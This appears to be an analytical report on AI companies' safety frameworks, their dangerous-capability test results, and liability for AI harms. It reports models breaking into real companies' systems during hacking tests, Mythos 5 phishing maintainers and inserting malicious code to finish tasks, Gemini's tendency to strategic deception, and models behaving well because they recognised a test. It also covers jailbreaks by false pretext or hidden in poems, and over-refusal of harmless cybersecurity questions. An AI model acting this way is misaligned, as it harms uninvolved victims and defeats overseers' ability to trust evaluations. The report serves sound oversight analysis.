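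Ergo is stronger, but still behind the leading models on most tests. Amazon (2026) reports that it scores 65.4 on a private set of software tasks, compared with 85.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a test of much longer tasks, it scores 20.5 and Opus 5.5 scores 60.1. Ergo narrowly beats both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark. Amazon made most of these measurements itself, but it has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is.

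Amazon may feel little urgency because its models are only modestly capable, but that doesn't explain why other companies spoke up sooner. Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, when it thought its models showed only early signs of danger. Suleyman wrote his essay on superintelligence just as Microsoft became free to train large models of its own. Ergo beats the previous generation of OpenAI and Anthropic models on Amazon's private software tasks, and both companies were already warning about catastrophe when they released models weaker than those.

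A second, better-supported explanation is that Amazon approaches AI safety as a cloud company, treating it as a matter of security and compliance. More than a third of its framework describes its existing security practices, including how long it keeps records of who entered a data centre. At re:Invent, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division, said that worries about privacy, cybersecurity and unpredictable costs were keeping some customers from using AI agents, according to MarketBeat. Amazon responded with products that give agents verifiable identities, collect evidence for compliance reviews and enforce limits on what agents may do.

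This way of thinking has strengths. One of the new products, Greenlight, turns plain-language instructions into rules that a computer can check separately from the model, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026). For example, an airline might require a person to approve any refund above $500. If an agent tried to pay out $900, Greenlight could block it regardless of the agent's reasoning, because the rules are enforced outside the agent's environment. This is closer to what Suleyman means by containment than most of Microsoft's code of conduct, which relies on training the model to obey. But Greenlight only enforces rules the customer has thought to write. It does nothing about a customer with bad intentions, or about a downloaded copy of Ergo that someone runs without Greenlight.

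The third explanation is that Amazon avoids the subject because it is controversial. Amazon sells models from companies that disagree about AI risk, so taking a side would mean contradicting some of its suppliers. Jassy's message about jobs counts against this explanation a little, because he must have known it would be unpopular. But Amazon could be frank about its workforce and still prefer not to discuss human extinction with customers.

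The three explanations could all be partly true, but they predict different things. If modest ability is the main reason, Amazon should say more and tighten its rules as its models catch up. This may soon be testable, since Business Standard reports that Amazon plans to train larger models. If the main reason is the security habit, Amazon would probably revise its framework to add more about permissions, monitoring and access, but still set no threshold for deception. Avoidance is the hardest to detect from outside, because a company that keeps its worries private looks much like one that has none. Amazon's internal test plans would help distinguish avoidance from the security habit. If its researchers already check whether models deceive them and the company chooses not to discuss it, that would point to avoidance. If nobody there has run such tests, the security habit is more likely.

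## What the companies' own safety tests found

Amazon concluded that Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite were below all three of its danger thresholds, and Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below all of its critical levels. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially help people carry out chemical or biological attacks.

A model may test below a threshold because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, because the testers failed to bring out an ability it has, or because the company set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. Bringing out an ability, which testers call elicitation, can depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a hacking exercise on 5 per cent of its attempts will probably fail if it gets only one, but it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50.

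### Amazon's Nova models

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, July 2025) compared Premier with Nova Pro, an earlier Amazon model. Premier did only slightly better on questions about hazardous biology, answering 84 per cent correctly against Pro's 82. It was much better at finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, scoring 48 per cent against Pro's 34. These comparisons show that Amazon's models were improving, but not how dangerous they were compared with other companies' models.

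Nemesys Insights then gave Premier 120 biology prompts, and three experts scored each answer blind. Premier refused 17 per cent and partly deflected another 18 per cent. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability necessary, but not sufficient, to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons.

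Amazon's threshold requires that a non-expert succeed reliably, so accurate but incomplete answers can fall well short of it. Premier's rating therefore partly reflects how high Amazon set the threshold. The study also couldn't measure Premier's knowledge of subjects on which it refused to answer.

The hacking tests had a similar problem. Premier did no better than Pro on 40 exercises, and Krishna and colleagues attribute several of Premier's failures to safety training or filters. In one exercise, Premier worked out how to attack a program, but a filter stopped it before it wrote the finished attack. If their explanation is right, the exercises measured Premier's guardrails as well as its skill. Amazon's framework calls for measuring a model's maximum capabilities, which testers can't do while filters are blocking its answers.

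Six months later, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reported that Lite had solved 10 per cent of the exercises without help and 15 per cent with guidance, compared with 2.5 and 7.5 per cent for Premier. On the same benchmark, Meta's Muse Spark scored 65 per cent, and Anthropic reported 93 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 of the 40 exercises. The companies ran the exercises differently, but the gap is so large that Nova's low scores are probably due mostly to low ability.

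Amazon also tested Lite on realistic computer networks on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. Its testers first let the model work alone, then gave it more context where it had failed, and finally had a person work alongside it. They found only marginal gains and concluded that Lite wouldn't enable a moderately skilled person to find and exploit valuable new flaws.

Low ability is also a good explanation for the results on automated AI research. METR read transcripts of Premier's attempts at six research engineering tasks and rescored the work. Every solution either failed to run properly or was clearly worse than the reference solution, and METR saw no sign that refusals were hiding greater ability.

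METR was more cautious about a simulation in which copies of Premier collaborated or competed on research projects. Amazon's AI judges flagged behaviour for review in 56 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 33 per cent for Pro. METR found no signs of sabotage or strategic deception in the logs, but filters had been running during the trials, so it advised Amazon to repeat some of them with the safeguards off. Amazon's report on Lite gives no results from such a repeat. METR also judged Lite below the threshold, relying mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied.

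The largest test of either model was an uplift study of Lite that Nemesys ran with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys put the model below the weapons threshold overall, but found that it meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for radiological attacks. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. Amazon doesn't give the size of the improvement, say what the comparison group could use, or report retesting with the stronger filters.

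### Google's Gemini models

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first of Google's models to reach the early-warning alert threshold for hacking. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking exercises, compared with six for the 2.5 models, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It had between 10 and 200 attempts at each exercise and needed to succeed only once. On two of the 11 it found an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them without one.

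Google then tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 newer exercises, each a complete attack with several stages, and the model finished none of them. With so many attempts, a lack of ability is a plausible explanation. But with only 13 exercises, a model that could solve one in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of failing them all. Google counted only finished attacks, so the score of zero doesn't show how close the model came. Google also didn't say what score would put a model at the critical level.

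According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Deep Think's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was enough to reach the alert threshold in August 2025. Google needed more study to determine whether the model had also reached the critical level, so it added safeguards and wrote an internal safety case. It later concluded that the model was below the critical level. By November, Google had redefined that level, and Deep Think's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, didn't reach even the alert threshold.

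Gemini 3 Pro had not become worse at biology. It did better than Deep Think on one group of laboratory questions, and its virology score had not changed significantly. But the old definition covered help with scientific procedures that would make a mass-casualty event substantially easier to cause, while the new one requires help that adds to the expected harm at a severe scale. Google considers the new definition closer to real-world danger, which is a reasonable aim because a model can explain a procedure that its user can't carry out. Still, we can't tell from the two ratings alone whether the newer model was safer or the alert had become harder to trigger.

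Google's other evidence supports its conclusion. Experts tried to get more help from Gemini 3 Pro than an attacker could get from the web, and found that it mostly saved time. Its answers to nuclear questions were generally accurate and actionable but contained little new information. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. This kind of trial comes closer to the real risk than written questions do, but Google published no figures from this one.

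To test manipulation, Google recruited 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. Google then measured whether people changed their opinions, donated money or signed a petition. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both had more effect than the flashcards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, which suggests Gemini had not become more manipulative but doesn't show that it is safe. Google wrote that the results were not near its alert threshold, without saying how large an effect would have to be to reach it.

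The most worrying finding, from outside testers, was that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model was poor at hiding its actions and at understanding its situation. It solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 on situational awareness.

This reassurance holds only while the model lacks those skills. Meta later ran Google DeepMind's stealth tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 61.0, the highest among models from four companies. That score isn't directly comparable with Google's count of solved challenges, but it suggests that Google can't rely for long on its models being poor at stealth.

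Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the hacking alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. By October 2026 Google could no longer rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached some of its thresholds, thezvi reports. Google's safety report on Argon runs to 217 pages, but he often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also complains that Google switched Argon's comparison model between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro so that Argon always came out ahead.

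### Meta's Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says that Muse Spark and rival models scored well above experts on tests of practical biology. Such tests can't show whether a model would help with an attack, so Meta worked with Faculty, an AI company, to design 44 tasks around the obstacles that usually stop attackers. Fifteen tasks concerned chemical weapons, 16 biological weapons, and 13 practical matters such as planning and avoiding detection.

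Meta made a serious attempt to draw out what the model could do. It used a version without alignment training, wrote instructions to overcome the remaining refusals, and excluded any answers that still refused. Because the model had no tools or internet access, Meta treats the results as a lower bound. Another AI model marked the answers using experts' marking schemes. Meta called answers "possibly enabling" if they averaged half the available marks and "likely enabling" if they averaged 70 per cent.

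Muse Spark reached at least the lower mark on 10 of the chemical tasks, eight of the biological ones and 12 of the practical ones. Partly on this evidence, Meta rated the unprotected model high risk. The best open-weight model in the comparison did about as well, reaching the mark on eight chemical, nine biological and 12 practical tasks. A company that measured marginal risk against the models already available could have argued that Muse Spark added no risk. Meta didn't make that argument, which fits its decision to leave other general-purpose AI out of its "net new" test.

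Meta's published scores may overstate the danger in some cases. Meta had planned to check the answers for critical failures, but the experts disagreed about what should count as one, so it left them out of the scores. An answer with a critical failure might therefore still have counted as enabling.

Meta rated the risk moderate or lower with its safeguards in place. Most of the published evidence for this rating is refusal rates. The table gives the percentage of prompts each system refused.

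| Test | Meta AI | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology prompts | 98.0 | 74.7 | 95.4 | 61.5 |
| Virology questions that experts said a model should refuse | 86.7 | 8.6 | 47.6 | 2.2 |
| Similar questions about human pathogens | 94.3 | 9.8 | 73.6 | 4.0 |
| Chemical weapons prompts | 99.4 | 88.4 | 97.6 | 96.6 |

The comparison favors Meta because the company tested its own finished product, including the filters, but tested its rivals' models through programming interfaces, which leave out any extra protections in the rivals' apps. The results do show that Meta AI refuses nearly all plainly worded requests of these kinds.

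Meta also tried five fixed tricks, such as hiding a request in a poem. Meta AI still refused at least 92 per cent of the BioTIER prompts, far above the 40 per cent that Meta's framework gives as an example. But real attackers can change tactics after a refusal. In a test on a wider range of prohibited requests, an AI attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time against Muse Spark, 37.6 per cent against GPT-5.4 and 31.7 per cent against Opus 4.6. Meta had only planned to look into adaptive attacks for chemical and biological requests. Its case for lowering the rating also relies on monitoring users, but outsiders can't check all of that case because Meta keeps some details of the monitoring secret to stop attackers getting round it.

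The safeguards also block legitimate work. The faster version of Meta AI refused 30 per cent of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 11 per cent for the underlying model.

Meta rated Muse Spark moderate for hacking because its skill was limited. The model solved 70 per cent of isolated tasks but none of 10 attacks that ran across several machines. Irregular, an outside testing company, explains in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that its test suites cover both single tasks and multi-stage operations.

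Meta's rating for loss of control depended more on a lenient threshold. In a test of AI agents, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 took none. Muse Spark passed because Meta's framework gives 50 per cent as an example of an acceptable maximum. Meta also based the rating on evidence that the model struggled to pursue a hidden aim without doing its main task worse.

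All these ratings apply to a model inside Meta's own products. Meta did not test what attackers could do by retraining the weights, because attackers had no access to them. It also postponed a full assessment of how much the model could help with new kinds of biological weapons. The ratings therefore can't be carried over to an open-weight release. Meta has since published separate reports on a version that coordinates several agents (*Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*) and on the next release (*Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*).

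### When a model recognises a test

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested (known as evaluation awareness) at the highest rate Apollo had observed. Muse Spark often identified Apollo's scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it.

A model can look safer than it is if it recognises when it is being tested. For example, a model might misbehave in 10 per cent of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, it will misbehave in 8 per cent of all the tests. If it recognises nine-tenths, it will misbehave in only 1 per cent, although its behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed.

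Meta followed up and found evidence that awareness of being tested had affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch. Statements that it might be being tested appeared in 19.8 per cent of Muse Spark's responses on public benchmarks, but in only 2 per cent on Meta's internal ones and close to zero on the tests of dangerous capabilities. The weapons and hacking results are therefore more trustworthy than the results on honesty.

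These figures count only what the model wrote, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. When Meta prompted models for evaluation awareness, Muse Spark scored 42.9, about the same as GPT-5.4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.4. Muse Spark may differ mainly in how often it mentions being tested without being asked. Meta acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out.

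thezvi reports that evaluation awareness is also much higher in Argon, with conflicting evidence about how much it matters. He quotes Argon deciding against hijacking a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. The model behaved well, but its reason might not apply when it thought nobody would write a paper.

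### Microsoft's MAI models

The evidence Microsoft has promoted for its MAI models is not enough to compare Microsoft with the other companies. Neither MAI Cyber 2 Flash's benchmark score nor the test scenarios for the code of conduct show whether an MAI model went beyond Microsoft's first screening, or how much it could help someone build a weapon.

### How far outsiders can check the results

In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi proposes that an outside reader should be able to follow a developer's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. By that standard, Meta's account of Muse Spark is the best of the three. A reader can follow it from the 44 tasks to the high rating and then to the refusal rates, but can't follow the part that depends on monitoring, which is secret. Meta's report is more than 150 pages long,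 while Amazon's report on Lite is nine.

| | Amazon, Nova 2.0 Lite | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Earlier Nova models | Earlier Gemini models | Rivals' hosted models and open-weight models |
| Outside testers | METR and Nemesys Insights | Mostly unnamed | Several named groups, including Apollo |
| Tests that others could repeat | Public benchmarks in biology, hacking and AI research | Public benchmarks in biology and AI research | Public benchmarks in every area of risk |
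| Important evidence outsiders lack | Data from the uplift study | The hacking exercises and the alert thresholds | The 44 attack tasks and details of user monitoring |

Outside testers did very different amounts of work. Apollo ran its own tests on Muse Spark, while METR mostly reviewed material Amazon gave it about Lite. Google's outside testers chose their own methods, but readers don't know who those testers are, so they can't judge the testers' expertise or look for their accounts of the work.

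Meta also tested a rival's model on MASK, a public test of honesty under pressure. It found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was honest 44.1 per cent of the time and its own Muse Spark 89.1 per cent. The Gemini result is consistent with what Google's outside testers had found about deception in Gemini 3 Pro. Meta has an interest in making a competitor look bad, but anyone with access to the models can repeat the test.

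Meta used several public tests on Muse Spark, including PropensityBench, which academics developed with Wang's former company, Scale AI, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. Muse Spark voiced suspicion of a test about ten times as often on public benchmarks as on Meta's private ones. The tests that outsiders can most easily repeat may therefore be the least reliable guide to how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

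## Whether the danger is a malicious user or the model itself

Meta rated Muse Spark separately for weapons and for loss of control, and the two dangers require different safeguards. To stop a malicious user, a company can train the model to refuse, check who its customers are and protect the model's weights from theft. These measures do little if the model itself misbehaves. The developer's staff use a model before anyone else, often with fewer restrictions than customers have, and they may give it access to the company's code and passwords.

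Banks face threats from both outsiders and their own employees. A guard at the door may stop a robber but not a cashier who embezzles, so banks also limit what each employee can do and have a second person approve large transfers.

If a coding model does something its developer would forbid on one task in 10,000, and staff give it 50,000 tasks a day, it will do so about five times a day inside the company, perhaps months before any customer uses it. Training the model to refuse questions about weapons won't change how often this happens.

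In its framework, Meta expects disasters involving weapons or hacking to come mostly from malicious use of models available to outsiders, but thinks loss of control may be about as likely in internal use as in any other use. If so, a company that adds safeguards only at release has already taken much of that risk.

### What each company requires

The table covers only the danger from the model itself, since all four companies have rules on misuse.

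| | Microsoft (February 2026) | Meta (April 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Amazon (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers misalignment or loss of control? | Yes, loss of control | Yes, loss of control | Yes, through a stealth level and two AI research levels | No |
| Thresholds? | None | Yes, for two outcomes, with provisional example scores | Yes, described in words | None |
| Covers internal use? | No separate rule | Yes, through regular risk assessments, with summaries for authorities "as appropriate" | Yes, but only high-risk uses | No separate rule |
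| What must the company do? | Pause if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate | Reduce the risk to moderate or lower before deploying a high-risk model or developing a critical one further | Find the remaining risk acceptable before release or high-risk internal use, with a safety case at the AI research levels | Nothing specific to this danger |

Microsoft's and Meta's speeches are probably a poor guide to how the two companies treat loss of control. Meta now defines how people could lose control of its models, although its best-known scientist spent years dismissing existential risk. Microsoft's AI chief says containment must come before alignment, but the company had set no threshold for loss of control by February 2026.

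This is partly because LeCun had left Meta before it wrote the new rules. The companies also took different approaches, with Microsoft waiting for better tests and Meta basing its thresholds on the failure of particular controls. Meta admits that it may not be able to foresee what harm such a failure would cause, but it assumes, as LeCun's critics might, that catastrophic harm would eventually follow.

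Microsoft could take the same approach now. But thresholds alone don't make Meta's models safer, as Muse Spark's narrow pass in the agent tests showed.

Microsoft also defines loss of control as something that happens "when deployed", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that escapes control in Microsoft's own laboratories. Amazon already watches its employees for unusual access to code and other sensitive material. It could watch AI agents in the same way, but its framework doesn't mention this.

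### The break-ins during Irregular's tests

In 2026, models from Google and Meta broke into outside companies' systems during tests of their hacking skill. Both companies had used Irregular, the testing firm that also assessed Muse Spark for Meta. Irregular is a Tel Aviv start-up founded in 2023 (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*).

The Gemini break-ins happened in May. Irregular had asked the model to retrieve information from an invented company, but a real company had the same name, and the test system was connected to the internet by mistake. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one real network. In two other tests it found login details exposed online and used them to enter real companies' systems.

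Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July. Google confirmed them publicly on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. That was about four months after the tests and about seven weeks after Google learned of the break-ins. Google said it had informed the three businesses and federal authorities. It didn't name the businesses or say which version of Gemini was involved.

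Meta disclosed its case sooner, on 5 August, though also on the day a news outlet reported it. It confirmed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Griffin and Metz identify the model as Muse Spark 1.1. According to Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, The Information, which broke the story, reported that the model had also changed the company's internal system. Meta said it had learned of the breach from Irregular but apparently didn't say when it happened. It promised a full retrospective, which doesn't appear to have come out.

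Both companies blamed a misconfigured test. Irregular said the Meta incident had the same cause as one Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that the model had not broken out of an isolated test environment (a "sandbox escape"). In a more alarming case that summer, an OpenAI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

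Neither Google nor Meta clearly broke its own rules on disclosure. Google DeepMind says it aims to inform governments when a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, so a break-in alone wouldn't trigger a report. Meta promises to update a model's published safety report after a "major incident", but doesn't define one.

Google's silence also makes other companies' records harder to interpret. For seven weeks, anyone relying on public information would have thought Gemini had never done this. No similar incident at Microsoft or Amazon appears to be public, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened, since those companies could also have stayed silent.

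### Human error, or a model that went too far

Kerns (2026) argues in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the details point to human error. The testers told Gemini to break into a company, gave it a name that led to a real company, and left it connected to the internet. In the Anthropic case, Griffin and Metz report that the company had told its model that everything was a simulation without internet access. A model told this could reasonably treat whatever it reached as part of the exercise. If an examiner gives a student locksmith the wrong address and the student opens a stranger's door, most people would blame the examiner.

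Models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all broke into real systems during tests involving Irregular. These companies train their models separately, so a shared mistake in the tests is a more natural explanation than four separate training failures. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, also attributes the Gemini break-ins to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner.

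But the misconfiguration explains only how the models reached the internet, not why they carried on once they were there. Companies that hire security testers normally give them a written list of permitted targets, and a good tester who came across a stranger's password would stop and ask. According to Hindustan Times, Gemini used logins that belonged to companies other than the one it was looking for. Those logins may have been a sign that it had reached the wrong systems.

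Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find and report weaknesses. The comparison is weak because Gemini, unlike bounty hunters, didn't have permission. Bounty hunters also report what they find, but Google itself didn't hear about the break-ins for about two months.

Google's best evidence that Gemini showed restraint is its statement that the model disconnected after identifying the systems as real. If that's correct, Gemini stayed within a limit that its testers had failed to enforce. However, Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*, a weaker source, says Gemini stopped after confirming that it had access. By then it had finished the job, so it might have stopped at the same point in a simulation. The test logs could show which account is right, but Google doesn't appear to have published them.

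The human-error explanation fits Meta's case less well. Muse Spark 1.1 reportedly altered the other company's system, and Meta didn't say that the model stopped on its own.

Other tests suggest that a capable model can go far beyond its instructions. With its safety restrictions reduced, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities, sent phishing emails to software maintainers and tried to insert malicious code, all to complete its assigned tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found this, according to Financial Express' *How Meta's AI breached a real-world corporate network*. The finding is only indirect evidence about Gemini or Muse Spark, and customers wouldn't normally get a model with reduced restrictions. But it makes it harder to assume that a model will attack outsiders only if someone tells it to.

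Human error better explains how Google's and Meta's models got onto the internet, and the models' poor judgement of limits at least partly explains what they did next. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, seems to accept that the setup was not the only problem. Gulf News reports her view that the incident showed why advanced AI systems need training to operate responsibly.

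None of this shows that the models had hostile aims. They may have been trying to do what the testers asked. That would probably count as an honest mistake under Google DeepMind's main safety paper, which leaves such mistakes mostly to ordinary safety engineering. That engineering failed here, and the mistakes reached real companies.

### Misuse of the same companies' models

People have deliberately misused these companies' models too, and in those cases the intent is much clearer.

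Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) that hackers backed by Iran, China, North Korea and Russia had used Gemini to research targets, fix code and write messages. Google found that Gemini made the hackers more productive but saw no sign that it gave them new kinds of attack. In November 2025 the group described malware that used Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus programs wouldn't recognise it. The malware was still in development, and Google had no evidence that it could break into a network.

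Microsoft's clearest case of malicious use involved OpenAI models it sold through Azure. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of using customers' stolen credentials to get into AI accounts, bypass the safeguards and resell access. Microsoft said people had used the service to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Some of the credentials came from public websites where customers had accidentally exposed them, much like the logins Gemini found in May 2026.

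Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model for gathering and analysing intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the researchers already had the weights.

These cases support the usual remedies for misuse. Google closed accounts, and Microsoft cut off stolen access and went to court. The Azure case had identifiable victims, whereas Irregular said it had found no harm from the Gemini break-ins. On this evidence, deliberate misuse has hurt more people so far than models exceeding their instructions. But neither has come close to causing the mass casualties that the four frameworks are meant to prevent.

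Google's November 2025 report describes a hacker linked to China who asked Gemini for help breaking into a system. Gemini refused, but it helped after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking competition. Six months later Irregular told Gemini it was in an exercise, and Gemini broke into real companies. In both cases Gemini acted on a false description, which was a lie by the hacker in the first case and a mistake by the testers in the second. Training a model to check whether it has permission to attack a target would help with both dangers.

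### What the incidents can't settle

Neither Google nor Irregular appears to have published the number of tests in which Gemini had an accidental internet connection. Three break-ins in 10 such tests would suggest that Gemini routinely ignores limits, while three in 1,000 would suggest that it nearly always respects them. News reports are also a biased sample, because a model that notices a real company's name and stops is unlikely to make the news.

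Counts of misuse have a different bias, because a company that finds plenty of misuse may be looking harder than the others. Google can look for hackers among people who use Gemini on its servers, but Meta can't watch what people do with Llama on their own machines. The Llama case became known because the Chinese researchers published papers about their work.

Even a complete record of small incidents would be weak evidence of how likely rare disasters are. If a catastrophe had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of ten years passing without one. The record of incidents so far therefore can't show that either misuse or misalignment is too unlikely to prepare for.

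A log of a model's actions isn't enough to establish what the model was trying to do. If a log records Gemini finding and using a password, the model might have mistaken the situation for a game, or it might have acted the same way whether or not the company was real. Its written reasoning might help, but models sometimes change what they write when they detect signs of a test.

### Protection that works for both

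Some protections guard against both dangers, so a company can adopt them without deciding which is greater. Google DeepMind points out that securing a model's weights against thieves also makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

Separating users' work from a company's internal systems has the same advantage. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that in October 2026 Meta hurried to fix a flaw in Muse just before launch. A "VM escape" means getting out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps one user's work apart from everything else on a server. The flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases. A malicious user could have exploited it, and an agent looking for a shortcut might have done so too.

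The tests themselves need this sort of protection. The companies choose many of their safeguards after seeing what a model can do, so someone has to run the model before anyone knows how dangerous it is. To measure its full ability, testers may also remove its refusals. Cutting off internet access would have prevented the break-ins, whether the fault lay with the setup or the model. Refusals and account checks wouldn't have, because the testers had permission to use the models and wanted them to hack.

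The written rules include little about containing a model during tests. Microsoft requires its outside testers to meet "relevant security standards". Meta's section on preparing a robust test environment covers how to get accurate results, but not how to keep the model inside that environment. Irregular said in August that it was writing a paper on how to contain models during hacking tests.

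## Who bears the harm under hosted, cloud-resold and open-weight release

The three businesses that Gemini broke into in May 2026 never agreed to take part in a hacking test. Most people an AI model might harm haven't agreed to the risk either. Developers, cloud providers and customers divide losses among themselves by contract, but the victims usually aren't parties to those contracts.

In a hypothetical case, a freight company pays $60,000 a year for a model that runs its booking agent. The agent gets stuck on a customs form, finds a hospital's password online and uses it to look for the missing details. In doing so, it damages the hospital's records, and the hospital has to cancel operations and loses $4 million.

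### When the developer hosts the model

Suppose the freight company bought Gemini from Google. Google could have trained the model not to use other people's passwords, and it can suspend the account once it notices what the agent is doing. The freight company could have kept the agent off the open internet, but the hospital could only have protected its passwords better.

If the hospital sues the freight company and wins, the freight company may try to recover the money from Google. Google Cloud's standard terms limit most claims to the fees a customer paid in the previous twelve months. Under that limit, the freight company would get back at most $60,000, or 1.5 per cent of the loss, even if the model was the main cause. Google's general terms for US consumers set the limit at a year's fees or $200, whichever is more.

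These limits don't bind the hospital, because it never accepted Google's terms. It could sue Google directly, but it would normally have to prove that Google was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage. Much of the evidence would be in logs that Google and the freight company hold. Patients in the EU may find it easier to claim. A revised EU directive treats software as a product and lets people claim for injuries from a defective product without proving carelessness, if the product reached the market after 9 December 2026. The directive doesn't cover a hospital's lost income.

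None of this would help much with the disasters that the four companies' frameworks cover, because no freight company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and perhaps no developer could either.

### The claims that clouds will pay for

The big cloud providers promise to protect customers only against third-party claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, will defend customers against such claims over Nova's output and pay any judgment, with no upper limit. Microsoft makes a similar promise for Azure's OpenAI service, subject to the conditions in its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. Google Cloud announced its own version in October 2023. These promises don't cover harms such as a damaged hospital database or an injured patient.

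Cloud providers probably covered copyright claims first because authors and artists were already suing AI developers, and business customers worried they would be sued next. Copyright losses are also easier to estimate than losses from an AI agent breaking into the wrong company's systems.

To be covered by Microsoft against copyright claims, a customer whose product generates open-ended text or code must keep on a filter that blocks jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Microsoft wrote this condition to protect itself from copyright claims, but the filter should also stop some people from getting help with weapons. Customers therefore have a financial reason to leave a safety feature on. A cloud provider could use a similar incentive to reduce physical harm, by offering to share the losses of customers who follow its safety rules.

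### Buying Claude through Amazon

If the freight company uses Claude through Bedrock, its account and bill come from AWS, but Anthropic is the seller. The contract in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* limits Anthropic's liability to the usual twelve months' fees and excludes lost profits. Anthropic will defend the customer without limit against intellectual-property claims.

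In return, the customer promises to defend Anthropic against any outsider's claim that relates to use of the model in breach of Anthropic's usage policy, and this promise has no limit either. If the hospital sued Anthropic, Anthropic could argue that breaking into a hospital breaches the policy and ask the freight company to pay. The freight company would reply that it only asked for help with a customs form. It seems unsettled whether an agent's unrequested break-in counts as the customer's "use".

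The contract works well for misuse, because a customer who sets out to hack a hospital should pay for the harm. It works much less well when the model itself misbehaves, because the party that promises to pay didn't train the model and may have had no warning.

### Who assesses a resold model

Claude falls outside both Amazon's and Microsoft's safety frameworks when their clouds sell it unchanged.

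| Model and cloud | Seller | Who assesses the model's safety | Who covers copyright claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Llama, Qwen or Kimi on Bedrock | AWS | The developer, if anyone | Not on AWS's list |
| Claude on Azure | Anthropic, through Azure's marketplace | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's GPT models on Azure | Microsoft | OpenAI, then Microsoft | Microsoft, with conditions |

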